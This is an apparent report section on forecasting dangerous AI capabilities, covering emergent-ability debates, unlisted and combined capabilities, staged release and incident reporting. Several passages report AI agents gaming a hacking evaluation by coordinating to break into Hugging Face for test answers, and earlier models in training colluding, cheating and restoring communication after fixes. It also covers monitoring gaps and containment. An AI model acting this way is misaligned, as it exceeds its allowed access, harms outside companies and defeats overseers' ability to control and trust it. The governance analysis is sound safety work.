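When a dangerous capability arrives early, the developer mainly loses preparation time. Suppose a dangerous level of hacking ability is three doublings away and the safeguards take a year to build. At eight months per doubling, the developer has two years. At 4.7 months it has 14 months, which is barely enough, and at two months it has only six months, half the time it needs. A developer can protect itself by starting work on the safeguards early enough for the fastest plausible trend, which is less of a burden than restricting every model in the meantime.

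### The dispute over sudden gains

Researchers disagree about whether a developer could predict such jumps. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums right, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

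Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how researchers score the tests. For example, if a task has 32 equally difficult, independent steps and the test gives credit only for completing all of them, steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
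|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A tester who made ten attempts at each level would probably see no successes in the first two rows, and might conclude that the ability appeared suddenly somewhere after 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the improvement was smooth. They also made image-recognition models seem to gain abilities suddenly by using similar all-or-nothing scoring.

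The Astra results fit this explanation quite well. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a comparison of the two models by the outside security firm Irregular, found that the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On Irregular's hard challenges, the rate rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top tier. The improvement was still large, but Sol already had a good deal of the ability that Zero Energy tests, despite scoring zero on it.

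The reply leaves much of the problem unsolved for someone deciding whether to release a model. An attacker who wants control of a network needs the whole attack to work, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that corresponds to the harm. In the table, improving from 90% to 99% at each step makes complete success about 21 times as likely. The danger would rise that steeply even if a better-designed test had shown smooth progress.

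A smooth measure also gives warning of a jump only if someone is tracking it beforehand. Anyone who counted steps in The Last Ones could see Opus 4.6 getting halfway through the attack before Mythos Preview finished it, but there are no steps to count for a capability that nobody has named. Even a smooth curve can be hard to forecast. AISI's time horizon is a continuous measure, for example, and new models still departed from its trend.

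Researchers have had some success predicting a known ability before it appears. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning weak models on a task made the ability appear earlier. They used this shift to predict when the ability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much compute. A developer could do the same with a safe stand-in for a dangerous task, though a fourfold increase may cover only one generation of models.

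Forecasts from earlier models can also be too high. Pimpale and colleagues' 2025 comparison of forecasting methods predicted that by the start of 2026 the best coding agents would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults. The best published scores at that time were about 80%. An error of that size is tolerable for planning, but not if the threshold for danger lies between the two figures. The later work on agents' benchmark profiles, described above, has a similar limitation.

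### A capability that nobody named

Clear examples of dangerous capabilities that no researcher had listed are surprisingly hard to find. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deception, help with weapons, AI development and awareness of being tested. Most of the capabilities that worried developers in 2026 are among those nine. This is good evidence that careful people can foresee the main dangers a few years ahead, at least in broad terms.

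Companies' own lists are shorter. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It lists a few other capabilities, such as working autonomously for long periods, as subjects for research without thresholds. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in the same revision, while the EU's code of practice requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. A company that decides not to track a danger can therefore miss it, even if researchers named it years ago.

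A new capability may also come from a kind of model that the tests don't cover. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which researchers used language models trained on genetic data to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made nearly 300, and 16 worked. CSIS stresses that the work needed experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it is little evidence of danger from novices. But a test of whether a chatbot can correct a laboratory protocol would not have detected this ability.

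The Astra models also formed hypotheses about the network, tested them by experiment and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges. Hacking was already on everybody's list of dangers, but this was a new way of succeeding at it. AISI learned about it by studying how the models approached the task as well as whether they succeeded. The ability to do original research could matter in areas far from hacking, as OpenAI's mathematical results suggest.

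A good record so far doesn't establish that the next model is safe. If 20 frontier models in a row had no dangerous unlisted capability, the earlier formula for trials without a success would still allow a chance of up to 13.9% that any given model has one. In the example from the section on capability limits, holding a model back was better than releasing it when the chance was above 5%. The true chance may be far lower, and it probably changes from one generation to the next. Developers who are confident that the model they are releasing has no such capability are relying mostly on judgement.

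### When listed capabilities combine

Most tests measure one skill at a time, but serious harm usually requires several. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. Each exercise covers a particular skill, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps on many machines. AISI built simulated networks, called ranges, to test the whole sequence, and Mythos Preview finished the first range only 30% of the time. In this case, the single-skill tests made the model look more capable of a complete attack than it was.

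Testing capabilities separately can make a model look less capable than it is. The nine capabilities in the 2023 list can be combined in 502 ways, including 36 pairs, which is far too many to set a threshold for each. A model might be only fairly good at hacking and at deception, and score below the threshold for both, but be dangerous because it can hide an intrusion while carrying it out.

Many copies of a model can also combine their discoveries. Suppose a task requires three separate discoveries and an agent has a 1% chance of making each one. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 300 agents working separately succeeds is about 0.03%. If the 300 can share what they find, the chance that the group makes all three is about 86%. Testing a single agent, even 300 times, would give almost no warning of this.

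The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was partly a surprise of this sort. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and many agents acted together to break into Hugging Face and find answers to the test. OpenAI was not testing whether a group of agents would organise themselves or attack a real company to score well.

There is a good case that OpenAI's thresholds covered the capability and only the containment failed. Hacking had been on the company's list since 2023, and OpenAI had rated models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying that later tests led it to believe its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. OpenAI was assessing itself, but the claim is plausible because its public products had protections that the evaluation lacked.

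But a High rating requires adequate safeguards before deployment, and these models caused harm earlier, during internal testing, so the requirement didn't fit the danger. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's later assessment of Astra did cover unauthorised actions during development.

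The list of thresholds was also incomplete, because none covered what a large group of agents could do together. CSIS describes the incident as dangerous capability and misaligned behaviour multiplying each other, which separate tests would tend to miss. Containment still looks like the more important failure. A threshold for groups of agents would have helped only if OpenAI had also built a test for it and acted on the result, while stronger isolation would have protected Hugging Face even if nobody had foreseen that the agents would cooperate.

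### Broad early-warning tests

A developer can look for unexpected capabilities with tests that involve many skills and give credit for partial success. The number of steps a model completes in a long simulated attack is more informative than whether it finishes, and tests of groups of agents are more informative than tests of a single agent. Reading the records of what the models did may matter most, because it can reveal an ability that the score doesn't measure. The automated search described earlier can suggest further places to look.

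Such tests go out of date quickly. A range like Zero Energy takes five months to build. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it roughly doubles in that time, and if it doubles every two months, it grows nearly sixfold. Anyone building a test therefore has to aim well beyond what current models can do, and accept that the test may look far too hard at first. AISI thought it had done this, but it still underestimated how quickly models would improve.

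Even a good early-warning test works only if weaker signs appear before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart consider that assumption insecure. It has held up fairly well in hacking, where graded tests showed progress before models completed the ranges. There is much less evidence for it in groups of agents or in abilities outside computing.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more people only if nothing worrying happens. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models first to selected partners and slowed some releases. Early users can find uses that the developer's testers never thought of.

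Suppose an unlisted dangerous ability appears once in a million tasks, and the early users give the model 100,000 tasks a day. Over 30 days, the ability has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. After a wider release with 10 million daily tasks, it would appear ten times a day, so the early stage greatly limits how often it can do harm before somebody knows about it. The developer still has to recognise the one case in a million. Selected partners also mostly have good intentions and may never ask for what an attacker would.

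The time available for this is shrinking. UK AISI found that in 2025 the best *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, now estimates the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If he is right about the current gap, restricting a model for two months uses up a third to a half of the time before others may offer something similar without restrictions. UK AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, so the gap could widen again.

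Staged release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, since the agents acted before any release. Developers can test a new model in stages inside the company, by introducing tools, access to colleagues' systems and large numbers of copies in separate steps. That would also make it easier to tell which step had produced a new ability.

### Incident reports and revising the list

The Hugging Face attack had an early warning. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training at OpenAI had coordinated with one another and cheated weeks earlier, which the company discovered after it caused an outage. OpenAI treated this unexpected ability as an ordinary security fault. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, and within days the agents had found a way to communicate again.

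CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require incident reports, recurring tests and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. If developers shared the reports, each could learn from the unexpected behavior others found. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 30% chance of noticing the first sign of a new danger. A company relying on its own observations would miss it 70% of the time, but if all five shared everything they noticed, they would miss it 17% of the time. The real benefit would be smaller because the companies use similar models and methods, so their chances of noticing aren't independent.

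California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A company might not have to report that agents cooperated unexpectedly in training if nobody was hurt, because the event might not meet the law's definition of critical. Reports of such events are the most useful for finding unlisted capabilities, but the events are also the easiest for a company to dismiss as bugs. A legal duty to report would probably need to cover these near misses and give some protection to companies that admit to them.

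Reports are useful only if somebody changes the list of thresholds in response. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. By that standard, OpenAI's April 2025 framework is due for a review.

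Frequent revision makes it easier for a company to loosen a threshold that its models are about to cross. A company could reduce this problem by letting its safety staff add capabilities to the list immediately, but requiring outside review before anyone removes one or loosens its threshold. The list would then tend to grow, and each addition needs a test, a response and somebody to maintain both. If preparing a test takes the five months AISI needed for Zero Energy, a developer that waits for confirmed harm before adding a capability may release one or two more models before it can test for that capability.
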